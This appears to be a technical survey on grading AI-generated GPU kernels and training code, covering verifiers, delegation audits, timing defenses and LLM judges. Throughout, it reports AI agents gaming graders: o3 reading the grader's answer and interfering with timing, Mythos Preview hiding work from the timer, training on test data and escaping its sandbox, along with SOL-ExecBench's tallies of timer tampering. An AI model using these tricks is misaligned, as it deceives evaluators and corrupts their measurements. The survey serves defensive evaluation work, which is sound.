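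For 14 tasks, mostly simple ones such as ReLU, the proof covers the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't bound the rounding error. Martínez and Sorensen describe a textbook matrix multiplication whose output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5 on one task, purely because of rounding. A more accurate method of addition reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, so the proof can't distinguish between them, and the grader still needs a numerical comparison.

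A grader usually has to judge code that an agent wrote in CUDA or Triton, not Kuiper. Driscoll and colleagues' Volta handles such code by deriving formulas from both kernels, much as Racer does. It proved that several versions of FlashAttention match plain attention, and it verified an AI-written convolution and three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. But it compares only the first block of each kernel, doesn't support square roots, and requires every memory address to be known in advance. These limits exclude most normalization kernels and the kernel with the repeated cache position. Unsupported instructions stopped Volta on 41 of Vu and Tan's 82 bugs.

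LARK compares a kernel with its PyTorch reference and produces a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents write the proof, but they can't change the statement to be proved, which follows from the task. Before LARK considers the result, it has to show that the kernel has no races. Let W be the set of memory locations that a thread writes between two barriers, and R the set that it reads. For any two threads j and k, the proof must establish

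Wⱼ ∩ Wₖ = ∅ and Wⱼ ∩ Rₖ = ∅

In other words, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes before the next barrier.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK on kernels for 12 single operations. With the model GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of them correct in PTX and 9 in CUDA. The failures were due to proofs the model couldn't finish, not faults in the kernels. LARK also rejected all 42 mutants, including six with a barrier removed or moved. This is good evidence that LARK doesn't accept wrong code. But because it rejects anything it can't prove, the result doesn't show that it can distinguish wrong code from correct code that is hard to prove.

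They then adapted ten kernels from widely used libraries to what LARK supports, and LARK verified nine of them. The tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c library, has a race in which one thread reads a cell while another is writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so its output is correct. Rejecting this kernel is right if the grader requires strict freedom from races, but it is a false reject if only the results matter.

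Each of these systems leaves out some of the faults that a grader needs to catch:

| System | What success establishes | Arithmetic | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | same output, no races or memory errors, at the shapes checked | exact | rounding, addresses that depend on the input |
| KernelArmor | no races or memory errors, under the preconditions | not compared | wrong results, races between kernels |
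| Volta | same output from the first block, no races | exact | rounding, square roots, asynchronous copies |
| Kuiper | specified output, no races or memory errors | exact for 86 of 100 tasks | rounding, code written directly in CUDA or Triton |
| LARK | same output as PyTorch, no races | exact | rounding, integer overflow, memory bounds, atomic additions |
| Browne and colleagues' system | same output, no races or memory errors | 32-bit floating point | reordered sums, most CUDA features |

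LARK treats integers as exact and memory as unlimited, so it would miss the overflows that make up more than half of KernelArmor's findings, as well as the 4,032 extra writes in flash-linear-attention. KernelArmor would accept a kernel that safely returns zeros. Using both would cover more, but only for kernels that both support.

Browne and colleagues avoid the problem of exact arithmetic. With Claude Opus 5, their system verified 22 of 30 tasks for both output and safety. The system can be stricter than most users would want. For example, it rejected a ReLU that returned −0 for −0 because the reference returns +0. Its comparison of outputs is also valid only if the kernel has no races, so it depends on a separate safety proof in VerCors.

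### What to do when a tool can't decide

A grader has to return a verdict even when these tools are inconclusive. If it fails every undecided submission, it will reject correct code, especially the fastest code, which uses the newest hardware features. In 13 of KernelArmor's 77 attempts, the verifier rejected a kernel that was more than 1% faster than the final one. The fastest rejected kernel had a potential bug in only four of those attempts. In seven, the verifier's result was inconclusive, and in two, the kernel used a feature that KernelArmor didn't support.

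If the grader instead passes every undecided submission, an agent selected for speed has a reason to write code that the verifier can't analyze. The kernel with the hidden trigger is an example. Volta can't analyze a branch that depends on the input, so it would refuse the kernel without finding the trigger, and the refusal is useful only if someone acts on it.

A reasonable compromise is to treat a confirmed race or memory error within the contract as a failure, and a proof that there are none as strong evidence of safety. For undecided submissions, the grader can instead run a sanitizer, fill memory with NaN, and repeat runs on more than one type of GPU. If such a submission would set a new record, a person should read its code before the speedup counts.

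## Catching submissions that pass without doing the work

Suppose a task asks for a new matrix multiplication kernel, and the submission calls PyTorch's own matrix multiplication instead. If the reference makes the same call, the two outputs can match bit for bit on every input. Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't expose the substitution, and neither do more inputs, odd shapes or metamorphic relations. A sanitizer finds no fault, and a proof that the submission matches the reference would succeed. The submission violates only the requirement that it do the arithmetic itself, so the grader has to check how it produced its output.

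The grader misses other shortcuts because it compares outputs in one run and measures speed in others. A submission can do all the work in the run that checks its output and much less in the timed runs.

### Delegation, reused answers and distorted timing

Delegation means handing the core work to a library that the contract required the agent to replace. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several forms of it that appeared during training. Some submissions only called the library. Others also contained a custom kernel, but they never ran it, ignored its result, or used it only to copy the library's answer. KernelGYM, the grader in *Dr. Kernel* (2026), rejects any submission that runs no Triton kernel. This check catches submissions whose kernel never runs, but it misses those whose kernel only copies the library's answer.

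A submission can also return an answer that already exists. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab saw submissions that calculated nothing and still passed, because the grader read their output from memory that contained the reference's answer. Finally, a submission can distort the timing by doing work where the clock doesn't record it or by changing the clock.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, gives an idea of how common some of these shortcuts are. Its grader rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common reasons were:

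| What the submission did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| calculated in lower precision and converted the result back | 259 (6.4%) |
| changed functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) |
| did work that the timer didn't record | 100 (2.5%) |
| returned stored answers during the timed runs | 67 (1.6%) |

The tolerance and the contract should deal with lower precision, but the other three have nothing to do with numerical accuracy. Delegation is missing from the table because the benchmark lets submissions use NVIDIA's libraries. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI processors, includes defences against delegation, reused answers and tampering with the timer in its specification. That seems right, because otherwise submissions that did these things wouldn't be breaking any rule.

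### How KernelAudit detects delegation

*KernelAudit*, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, audits six graders to see what they let through. It gives every submission three duties:

- Right output: it matches the reference on valid inputs, within the tolerance.
- Own implementation: its own code does the core work, apart from library calls that the contract permits.
- Honest timing: the measured time covers all the work that produces the output.

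A submission passes only if it fulfils all three. For the second duty, the tool tests whether the output depends on forbidden library work:

1. It runs the submission and records which PyTorch operations it calls, with an estimate of the work in each.
2. It ignores the calls that the contract permits and picks out the remaining ones that do a substantial part of the work.
3. It runs the submission again on the same inputs, but replaces the results of those calls with random noise of similar size and spread.
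4. It compares the original output y with the new output ỹ, entry by entry, and takes the largest relative change, |y − ỹ| / |y|. If this exceeds 0.001, the submission fails.

Suppose a submission multiplies two matrices with its own kernel, discards the result and returns the library's product. When the test replaces the library's product with noise, the output changes and the submission fails. A submission that calls the library but returns its own product passes this test because its output stays the same. Searching the source code for library calls would not distinguish between the two submissions.

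Code can also call NVIDIA's libraries without going through PyTorch. The tool therefore records which kernels run on the GPU and compares their names with a list of 23,666 kernel names from two NVIDIA libraries. This second check could miss code that delegates its work to any other library.

Li and colleagues tried the tool on 60 submissions they had built to delegate the work. The implementation checks caught 52, and the output tests caught another four. Most of the misses came from operations whose work the tool underestimated or didn't recognize.

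### What six graders accepted

The audit covers 716 records, each pairing a submission with its task and reference. The two main collections supply 470 of them: 241 kernels from CUDA-L1, a system trained to optimize CUDA code, and 229 from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer. Another 178 are Triton kernels, 60 are the deliberate delegators, and 8 are handwritten. The tool passed 172 records, failed 397 and gave no verdict on 147.

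The graders include KernelBench, KernelGYM, DeepReinforce's grader and the one in *MusaCoder* (2026), which has a separate category for cheating. Li and colleagues rebuilt the last two from published descriptions and tested KernelGYM without its check that a Triton kernel runs. Each percentage below is a share of the records that the grader accepted and on which the audit reached a verdict.

| Grader | Its check for delegation | Failed the audit, all records | Failed the audit, two main collections | Faulty by human review, two main collections |
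|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | blocks some PyTorch functions | 56.4% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| KernelBench | none | 65.8% | 69.8% | 49.7% |
| KernelGYM | none, as tested | 66.9% | 70.8% | 51.6% |
| robust-kbench | none | 63.7% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| DeepReinforce | none | 62.6% | 64.8% | 50.6% |
| MusaCoder | searches the source for PyTorch calls | 51.7% | 59.3% | 50.6% |

In the two main collections, 229 of the 268 failed records broke the implementation rule by delegating forbidden work. Depending on the grader, 52% to 68% of the accepted records in these collections delegated forbidden work, while only 4% to 10% gave wrong outputs.

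But Li and colleagues wrote that rule themselves. The prompts behind the two main collections generally didn't forbid library calls for the core work, so many of these agents hadn't been told the rule they broke. Some delegation was also accidental. In 17 CUDA-L1 records, the custom code failed to compile in the audit's software environment, and the submission fell back on PyTorch.

For the last column, two people reviewed a sample of 120 records without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third settled the 29 on which they disagreed. Their standard allowed library work that a submission openly declared. By that standard, the audit caught 96% of the faulty records but also failed 37% of the clean ones (a specificity of 0.626).

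One dispute concerns a handwritten kernel for part of the Llama language model. NVIDIA's library computes the three matrix products in 5,435 microseconds and the handwritten kernel does a final step in 21, so the library accounts for 99.6% of the GPU time. All six graders accepted the submission, but it failed the audit. Both reviewers called it clean because its description includes the phrase "unchanged GEMMs", meaning that the matrix products stay as they were. The dispute is only about whether the contract permits the library calls, since everyone agrees on what the code does.

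The human estimates are the better guide to how often these graders accept unacceptable work. These estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that run from about 29% to 57% across the six graders, and the two reviewers agreed about delegation only 80% of the time. Even so, roughly half of what each grader accepted from the main collections seems to have been unacceptable.

A simpler test for delegation measures the share of running time spent in the submission's own kernels, and flags the submission if that share is half or less. On 114 of the reviewed records, this test found 33 of the 34 submissions that delegated, but also flagged 48 of the 80 that didn't. KernelAudit's implementation checks found 29 of the 34 and flagged 14 of the 80. One submission that the simpler test flagged was a softmax kernel that ran for 2.84 of 7.17 microseconds, although the reviewers found no delegation.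 On such a small task, the time spent outside the kernel can easily exceed the time spent in it.

KernelAudit often fails to reach a verdict. Li and colleagues used it to choose one submission per task from pools of five. It found an acceptable one for only 62 of 232 tasks, and human review found at most two of those 62 to be faulty. The six graders each chose a submission for between 93 and 210 tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices were faulty.

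### Fresh inputs, repeated calls and separate processes

The audit found no timing violations in the 716 records. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit caught both test submissions that tampered with the timer but missed the one that hid work from it. Preventing reused answers and distorted timing works better than looking for signs of them afterwards.

The grader should generate its inputs after the submission is final, using a seed that the submission can't predict. It should also change the input values before every timed run and check some of the outputs from those runs, so that a stored answer will be wrong and can be caught. SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, which stops a submission from recognizing an input by its address. But the copy contains the same values, so the benchmark relies partly on an AI judge to catch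 submissions that recognize those.

Calling code repeatedly can catch faults that depend on earlier calls. In Li and colleagues' audit, one kernel was correct on the first call, but three quarters of its output was outside the tolerance on the second and third. A planted fault that returned an outdated answer passed the same three-call test, so a few repetitions can't rule out such faults.

A submission that runs in the grader's own process may be able to read the reference's answer or change the timer. SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process, which protects the other submissions, but it also sends the reference's outputs to that process. It would be safer to send the submission's output to a process the submission can't reach and compare it with the reference's output there. The clock should also be outside the submission's process, and the grader should wait until the GPU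 has finished all its work before reading the clock.

Such precautions can also restrict code that does the required work. SOL-ExecBench does not allow submissions to run several streams of GPU work in parallel, because some submissions had used parallel streams to hide work. Its designers accept that the rule also excludes some legitimate optimizations.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests a kernel inside a working language model and runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes. Later steps of the model use the kernel's output immediately, over thousands of calls, so a stale output soon corrupts the model's result and postponed work shows up as a delay. A kernel that delegates its work to a library would still pass, because the library call returns the right answer and its timing is accurate.

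### Speeds that the hardware can't reach

A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second. A kernel that does all the work therefore takes at least

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / memory bandwidth)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an NVIDIA H100 GPU needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format. The 137 billion operations take at least 0.14 milliseconds at the GPU's peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Moving the three matrices takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so the minimum run time is 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, it has skipped part of the work or the measurement is wrong.

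This check would have exposed the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. KernelBench's ReLU task requires reading and writing 12.9 gigabytes in total, which takes an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a kernel that moves all the data can be at most about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. GPT-5.5's kernel recorded a 374-fold speedup on a similar GPU, so the grader could have flagged it without testing it on negative inputs.

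The limit has to match the precision the contract allows. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calculates it for 16-bit arithmetic, because a limit based on a slower format would flag legitimate 16-bit kernels. It treats a time more than 10% below the limit as suspicious.

Most shortcuts don't produce impossible speeds. If a matrix kernel that computes every product takes 0.20 milliseconds, one that skips a quarter of them might take 0.15 and stay above the limit. A library call can't beat the limit either. SOL-ExecBench derives its limits from input shapes alone, so a kernel that legitimately exploits repeated values could run faster than its limit. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

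### Language models as judges

A language model can read the submission and judge whether it does the work. This is a good way to catch submissions that delegate to a library, since the call is often easy to see in the source.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested such judges on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Agents could see and edit most of the test cases, but the researchers held back up to 30%. Each judge was given the problem and the final program. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The held-out tests added little. Three solutions that worked only because the tests were poor passed all the held-out tests, and four honest attempts failed them because of a slow algorithm or a missed special case.

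The evidence for the judges comes from only a few cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues count 12 in the 308 submissions they used to compare judges, and by their breakdown only about four of these were on the clear problems. They also expect judges to do worse on larger programs.

Later results support that caution. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on 517 longer coding sessions that an AI wrote and engineers checked. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and 63% when it could compare several sessions at once. Current models would probably do better, but these figures show that success on short contest programs doesn't guarantee success on longer sessions.

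EvilGenie's finding about held-out tests doesn't carry over to kernels. Its held-out tests were a random sample of the same test set as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. Zhang and colleagues used hidden tests that changed the sign and size of the inputs, and these tests affected the results on 11.6% of KernelBench problems.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels, GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and Claude alone flagged another eight. Zhang and colleagues count four of the six as cheating and the other two as legitimate specialization for one shape.

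One of the four kernels computes a loss with the wrong values along one axis of a matrix. The output is an average over a billion random entries, so the mistake hardly changes it. Tests on the hidden inputs didn't catch it, but a judge can see it at once. Another kernel stops multiplying a running product once it reaches exactly zero and fills in zeros from there. Claude's explanation that this fails for inputs of 1 or more is wrong, because zero times any finite number is zero. GPT-5.5 pointed out that the kernel differs from the reference only if a NaN or an infinity follows. If the contract excludes those values, the kernel is a correct optimization, although its speed depends on the inputs.

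Requiring both judges to agree also discards real faults. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for NaN and other special cases, which matter if the contract covers them. The judges were told to check whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, which is why both flagged the legitimate specializations. Judges should instead be given the contract and check kernels against it.

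For known shortcuts, fixed rules can beat an LLM judge. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) studied an AI agent that reconciled delivery records and could inflate its own score. A check with two rules caught all 14 attempts to inflate the score, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, caught nine. Each wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini also flagged none of 30 scripted runs that used a shortcut its instructions didn't name, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The study is small and its judge is weak, but this last result matters because unfamiliar shortcuts are the main reason to add a judge to a set of rules.

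*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanatory text in a submission can also mislead judges, and that cheating submissions contained more of it when the model was trained with a judge. A grader can remove comments before the judge reads the code. It can also give the judge evidence that the submission doesn't control. *BAITBENCH* (2026), for example, gives its judges recomputed scores and a record of the files each agent read and wrote. For a kernel, that evidence would include the library calls, the result of the noise test and the measured time compared with the hardware limit.

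## Applying the checks to AI R&D evaluations and training code

RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, includes tasks in which agents speed up small and large programs. In one, the agent writes a Triton kernel for prefix sums, or running totals (3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8), and the grader compares the kernel's output with a correct answer. In another, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The agent has to make the script finish sooner on four H100 GPUs, but the resulting weights must be nearly the same as those from the original script. The absolute differences between the two sets of weights, summed over all the weights, must stay below 5.3.

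That limit only works if fine-tuning moves the weights much further than 5.3 in total. Otherwise, a script that returned the starting weights unchanged would pass, just as a kernel that returns zeros passes when the tolerance is larger than the correct output. The evaluator can check for this by measuring the distance between the starting weights and the reference's final weights.

### How models inflated their scores

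METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on such tasks. One of its submissions for the prefix-sum task returned the answer that the grader had already computed and interfered with the timing. In HCAST, METR's wider collection of software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated or tried to in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one task it eventually tried to cheat in every run. METR suggests this may be because agents could read RE-Bench's entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

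Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added four instructions to the fine-tuning task and ran o3 20 times with each. Asking it to solve the task in the intended way made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an agent to follow even a clearly written contract.

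METR looked for cheating by reading the highest-scoring runs and by having another model review transcripts. In a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found five cases, only two of which showed up with both methods. It would have found three by reading only the top runs.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on six AI research tasks, including a kernel task and the language-model training task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a best speedup of 399× on the hard version of the kernel task. Anthropic equates a 200× speedup with eight hours of human work and 300× with 40 hours. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold moved the same model from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark,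 so these scores are hard to compare unless the scaffold stays the same.

Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in this suite. In the training task, it moved the computation into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Comparing outputs would not have exposed either cheat. Anthropic automatically reviews transcripts for cheating, and it excluded the flagged trials from the final scores.

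Speed tasks can also reward lucky timings. In one internal session, Mythos Preview finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The false gain is only 1.4%, and a grader can avoid crediting it by timing the chosen submission again.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the suite. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, explains that recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of the tasks. Anthropic now uses CoBench, in which a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to identify the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer, so CoBench doesn't need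 to test whether optimized code is correct.

Speed-up tasks are still used elsewhere. For the same card, METR tested Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models on similar tasks. Entrants in the public competition must reach a fixed loss on held-out text, so they can change the training method itself, but a grader then can't check their weights against a reference's.

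Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The incident is a reason for graders to keep the reference's answers on a different machine, not just in a different folder.

### Re-grading KernelBench

Zhang and colleagues changed how KernelBench grades kernels and then measured how much the scores fell. Each of seven models wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. A correct kernel had to match the reference, within a tolerance of 0.001, on four versions of the inputs:

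| Inputs | Faults they are meant to expose |
|---|---|
| original values | basic mistakes |
| multiplied by 3 | overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the inputs |
| multiplied by 0.01 | mistakes near zero, such as in the constant that prevents division by zero |
| multiplied by −1 | code that works only for positive numbers |

Reversing the signs caught the most kernels, including the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. Scaling also caught faults, including one in a kernel that computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is right, but it can subtract two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The output was off by less than 0.0001 on the original inputs and by as much as 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

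Turning on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline caused most of the fall in GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×, and these tests caused the rest. On the 100 single-operation tasks, the new tests lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90×. On the tasks that chain several operations, the baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the tests then lowered it to 0.85×.

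If the falsely accepted ReLU kernel had scored 1× instead of 374×, GPT-5.5's original average on single operations would have been about 1.29× instead of 1.37×.

The number of tasks affected shows the same split between the two changes. Zhang and colleagues counted a task under "baseline" if TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and under "tests" if at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on another version.

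| Tasks | Baseline only | Tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 100 chains of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 50 whole networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| **All 250** | **53** | **29** | **6** | **162** |

TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, while tricks like the ReLU shortcut are easiest in simple operations that contain neither.

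#### Whether the new baseline is fair

The new baseline is more realistic, since PyTorch users can turn on TF32 with one line of code, but it may be unfair to some submissions. One task multiplies matrices and then applies four steps that need less computation. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library and merged the other steps into one kernel, which resulted in 0.21 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes most of the time, so merging the other steps saves little. That explains the lack of a speedup, but not why the submission was almost five times slower than PyTorch.

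More likely, the submission's multiplication ran in full 32-bit precision while PyTorch's ran in TF32, which can be up to eight times as fast. The team says its method substitutes a new time for the baseline, and acknowledges that the change penalizes submissions that call NVIDIA's library. If this explanation is right, part of the fall to 0.88× comes from a setting missing from the prompt. With 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on the chained tasks. The agent's contract should specify which precision settings the baseline will use.

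#### How stricter grading can raise a score

Zhang and colleagues average the speedup over correctly solved tasks only. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup on them rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The stricter check mainly removed slow kernels that add up many numbers. METR avoids this problem by counting unsolved tasks as 1×, so rejecting more submissions cannot raise its score.

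#### The shortcuts that remained

Besides the loss that used values along the wrong axis and the running product that stopped at zero, Zhang and colleagues count two other kernels that survived both changes as cheating:

- One network scales each of 32 vectors to length 1 and then scales all of them together. Their combined length is √32 unless one of them is zero or nearly so, and Gemini 3 Flash's kernel simply divided by √32 instead of measuring it.
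- Another network reads a sequence step by step from a random starting state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from zeros. After 512 steps the difference was smaller than the tolerance, and the speedup was only 2%.

"Cheating" seems too strong for some of these. Only the loss with the wrong axis computes the wrong function for ordinary inputs. Dividing by √32 is correct unless the contract covers zero vectors. The network with the random starting state gives a different output on every run, so the evaluator should fix its task by supplying the starting state as an input.

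When the team hid the input generator and the exact sizes from the models, the new kernels for these four tasks no longer contained the shortcuts. But hiding the sizes from every agent would also prevent legitimate specialization, so it is better to hide only the test values. The four fixed versions of the inputs are easy to anticipate now that they are public, so a grader should draw its scale factors at random after the agent has finished.

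### Checking a single training step

Two correct training runs can end with different weights, because a small rounding difference in one step affects every later step. Suppose each step adds a new difference r and makes the existing difference grow by a fraction g. After T steps, the total difference is

r · ((1 + g)ᵀ − 1) / g

If g is 5%, the limit on the difference is about 13r after 10 steps and 2,600r after 100. After 1,000 steps it is about 3 × 10²² times r, which is too large to be useful. Exact relations are therefore most useful within a single step, before differences grow. The grader should turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because two runs may otherwise draw different random numbers.

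#### Later words must not affect earlier predictions

Most language models learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If two texts have the same first t tokens, the model must therefore make the same predictions at the first t positions. If it doesn't, information about the tokens it is supposed to predict is leaking into its predictions. This fault is dangerous in a speed task because it lowers the training loss, so the faster script may seem to train a better model.

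A fast attention kernel might handle tokens in blocks of 64 and skip every block that lies entirely in the future. If it doesn't hide the later tokens in the current block, up to 63 of them can affect a prediction. Changing only the last token of a long text would reveal the bug only at positions in the last block. The grader should instead change every token after position t, for several values of t that don't fall on block boundaries. With a deterministic kernel, the predictions up to position t should be exactly the same before and after the change, because a hidden token gets a weight of exactly zero.

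A model that ignores all earlier tokens also passes, so the grader should check that changing an early token affects later predictions. Some correct models fail the relation. Certain mixture-of-experts models send each token to one of several subnetworks and limit how many tokens each subnetwork accepts, so a later token can displace an earlier one.

#### Small batches must add up to a large one

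If a batch doesn't fit in memory, a script can split it into smaller ones, add up their gradients and then adjust the weights once. This technique is called gradient accumulation. If small batch k has nₖ tokens with a total loss of sₖ, the average loss over the whole batch is

(s₁ + … + s_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

A common mistake is to compute each small batch's average and then average the results:

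(s₁/n₁ + … + s_K/n_K) / K

The two formulas give the same result if all the small batches have the same number of tokens. But suppose one has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 990 with an average loss of 4. The right average is 3.98, but the wrong formula gives 3.00 because it counts each token in the short batch 99 times as much as a token in the long one.

In October 2024, the developers of Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models, reported this mistake in several widely used training libraries, including Hugging Face's. The faulty code ran normally and the loss still went down. Comparing one large batch with several small ones exposes the mistake in a single training step, provided the small batches contain different numbers of tokens. The relation doesn't hold for networks with batch normalization, which rescales numbers using averages over each small batch.

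The grader should compare gradients, not the weights after the optimizer step. Many scripts use Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its typical recent size. If a fault makes every gradient ten times too large, Adam divides by a number that is also ten times too large and takes almost the same step, so comparing weights would miss the fault. Comparing weights can also cause false alarms. Where the correct gradient is almost zero, rounding can change its sign, and Adam's first step then moves that weight in the opposite direction.

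#### One GPU and several must agree

Large training runs split the data, the weights or both across many GPUs. This changes where each calculation happens but not what the program should compute, so the loss and gradients should match those from a single-GPU run, apart from rounding. The grader can test this on a small version of the model that fits on one GPU.

TTrace, a tool from 2025, compares the intermediate results of a distributed run with those of a trusted single-device version, using tolerances derived from an analysis of rounding. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for distributed training. Comparing intermediate results also shows where a fault begins, which an agent needs to know when fixing its code, though a grader doesn't.

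Another relation is that GPUs holding copies of the same weights must keep them identical. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, a bug caused some of these copies to diverge. TrainCheck, also from 2025, learns such rules from correct training runs. Tested on reproductions of 20 real training errors that had raised no error message, it caught 18 within one training step. For grading, someone should compare the learned rules with the contract, because a rule might describe an incidental feature of the reference that a faster script is allowed to change.

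### Comparing longer runs

A script that trains on only every second batch can satisfy all of these relations, because they compare the script with itself. The grader also has to compare it with the reference and count how many tokens it processes.

Runs that start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order should have similar losses for a while. The evaluator can measure how similar by running the reference several times and varying only what the contract leaves open, such as the order of additions or the number of GPUs. The spread of the losses at each step gives a tolerance. A wrong learning rate or a skipped batch usually shows up within a few dozen steps, long before rounding differences become large.

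At the end of training, only statistical comparison is possible. Suppose the final loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the evaluator trains four models with each script, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of about 0.003. A true increase in loss of 0.01 will probably be visible, but an increase of 0.002 will not. The contract should specify the largest increase that matters, and the evaluator should run enough seeds to detect it.

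### Repository code and undecided differences

Much research code, such as data loaders and experiment managers, doesn't produce one main numerical result. Graders for such code usually run the tests written by the repository's developers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied how much such tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects for AI tools to fix. The study covered 877 fixes, or patches, from three tools, and every patch had passed the benchmark's tests.

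SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. They then used differential testing, with the developers' own patch as the reference. Their tool, PatchDiff, works as follows:

1. It finds functions that call the changed code and that existing tests already call directly.
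2. It shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each of these tests 20 times with both patches and discards the unreliable ones.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
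| right | 4 (5.2%) |
| undecided | 51 (66.2%) |

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy had a bug that made it reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The developers corrected the check, but the AI's patch skipped it whenever the option was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

One undecided case involves the plotting library Matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file failed because one part of the figure couldn't be saved. The AI's patch leaves that part empty when the figure is reloaded, while the developers' patch keeps it accessible. The problem report doesn't specify which behaviour users need.

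Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, counting only the clear cases. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. A grader that rejected every patch whose behavior differed from the reference would also reject many acceptable ones.

After auditing 33 studies and benchmarks in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly treat a difference as strong evidence of a fault only if the input is valid for the task and the expected behaviour follows from the requirements. They also recommend recording which tests influenced the choice of a patch and which the evaluator held back, since passing a test that the agent used to select its patch is weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

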